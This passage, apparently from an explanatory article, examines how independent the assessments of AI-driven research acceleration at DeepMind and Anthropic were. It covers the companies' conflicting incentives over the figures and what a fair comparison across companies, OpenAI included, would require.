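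The assessments were not equally independent either. DeepMind assessed itself. Outsiders assessed Anthropic, but Anthropic controlled what they could publish. Both companies also have reasons to prefer a higher figure and reasons to prefer a lower one. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during METR's visit. But a finding that AI has sharply accelerated research can also require a company to take further precautions under its own safety policy.

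Results from other companies would help to separate these explanations, but they are hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic each track their own version of the Epoch index, and these versions can include different benchmarks and unreleased models. A fairer comparison would score every company's models on the same tests and date each model from when the company's staff first used it widely. It would also need each company's monthly experiment compute, because without it nobody could tell whether a company that sped up had better researchers or just more chips.
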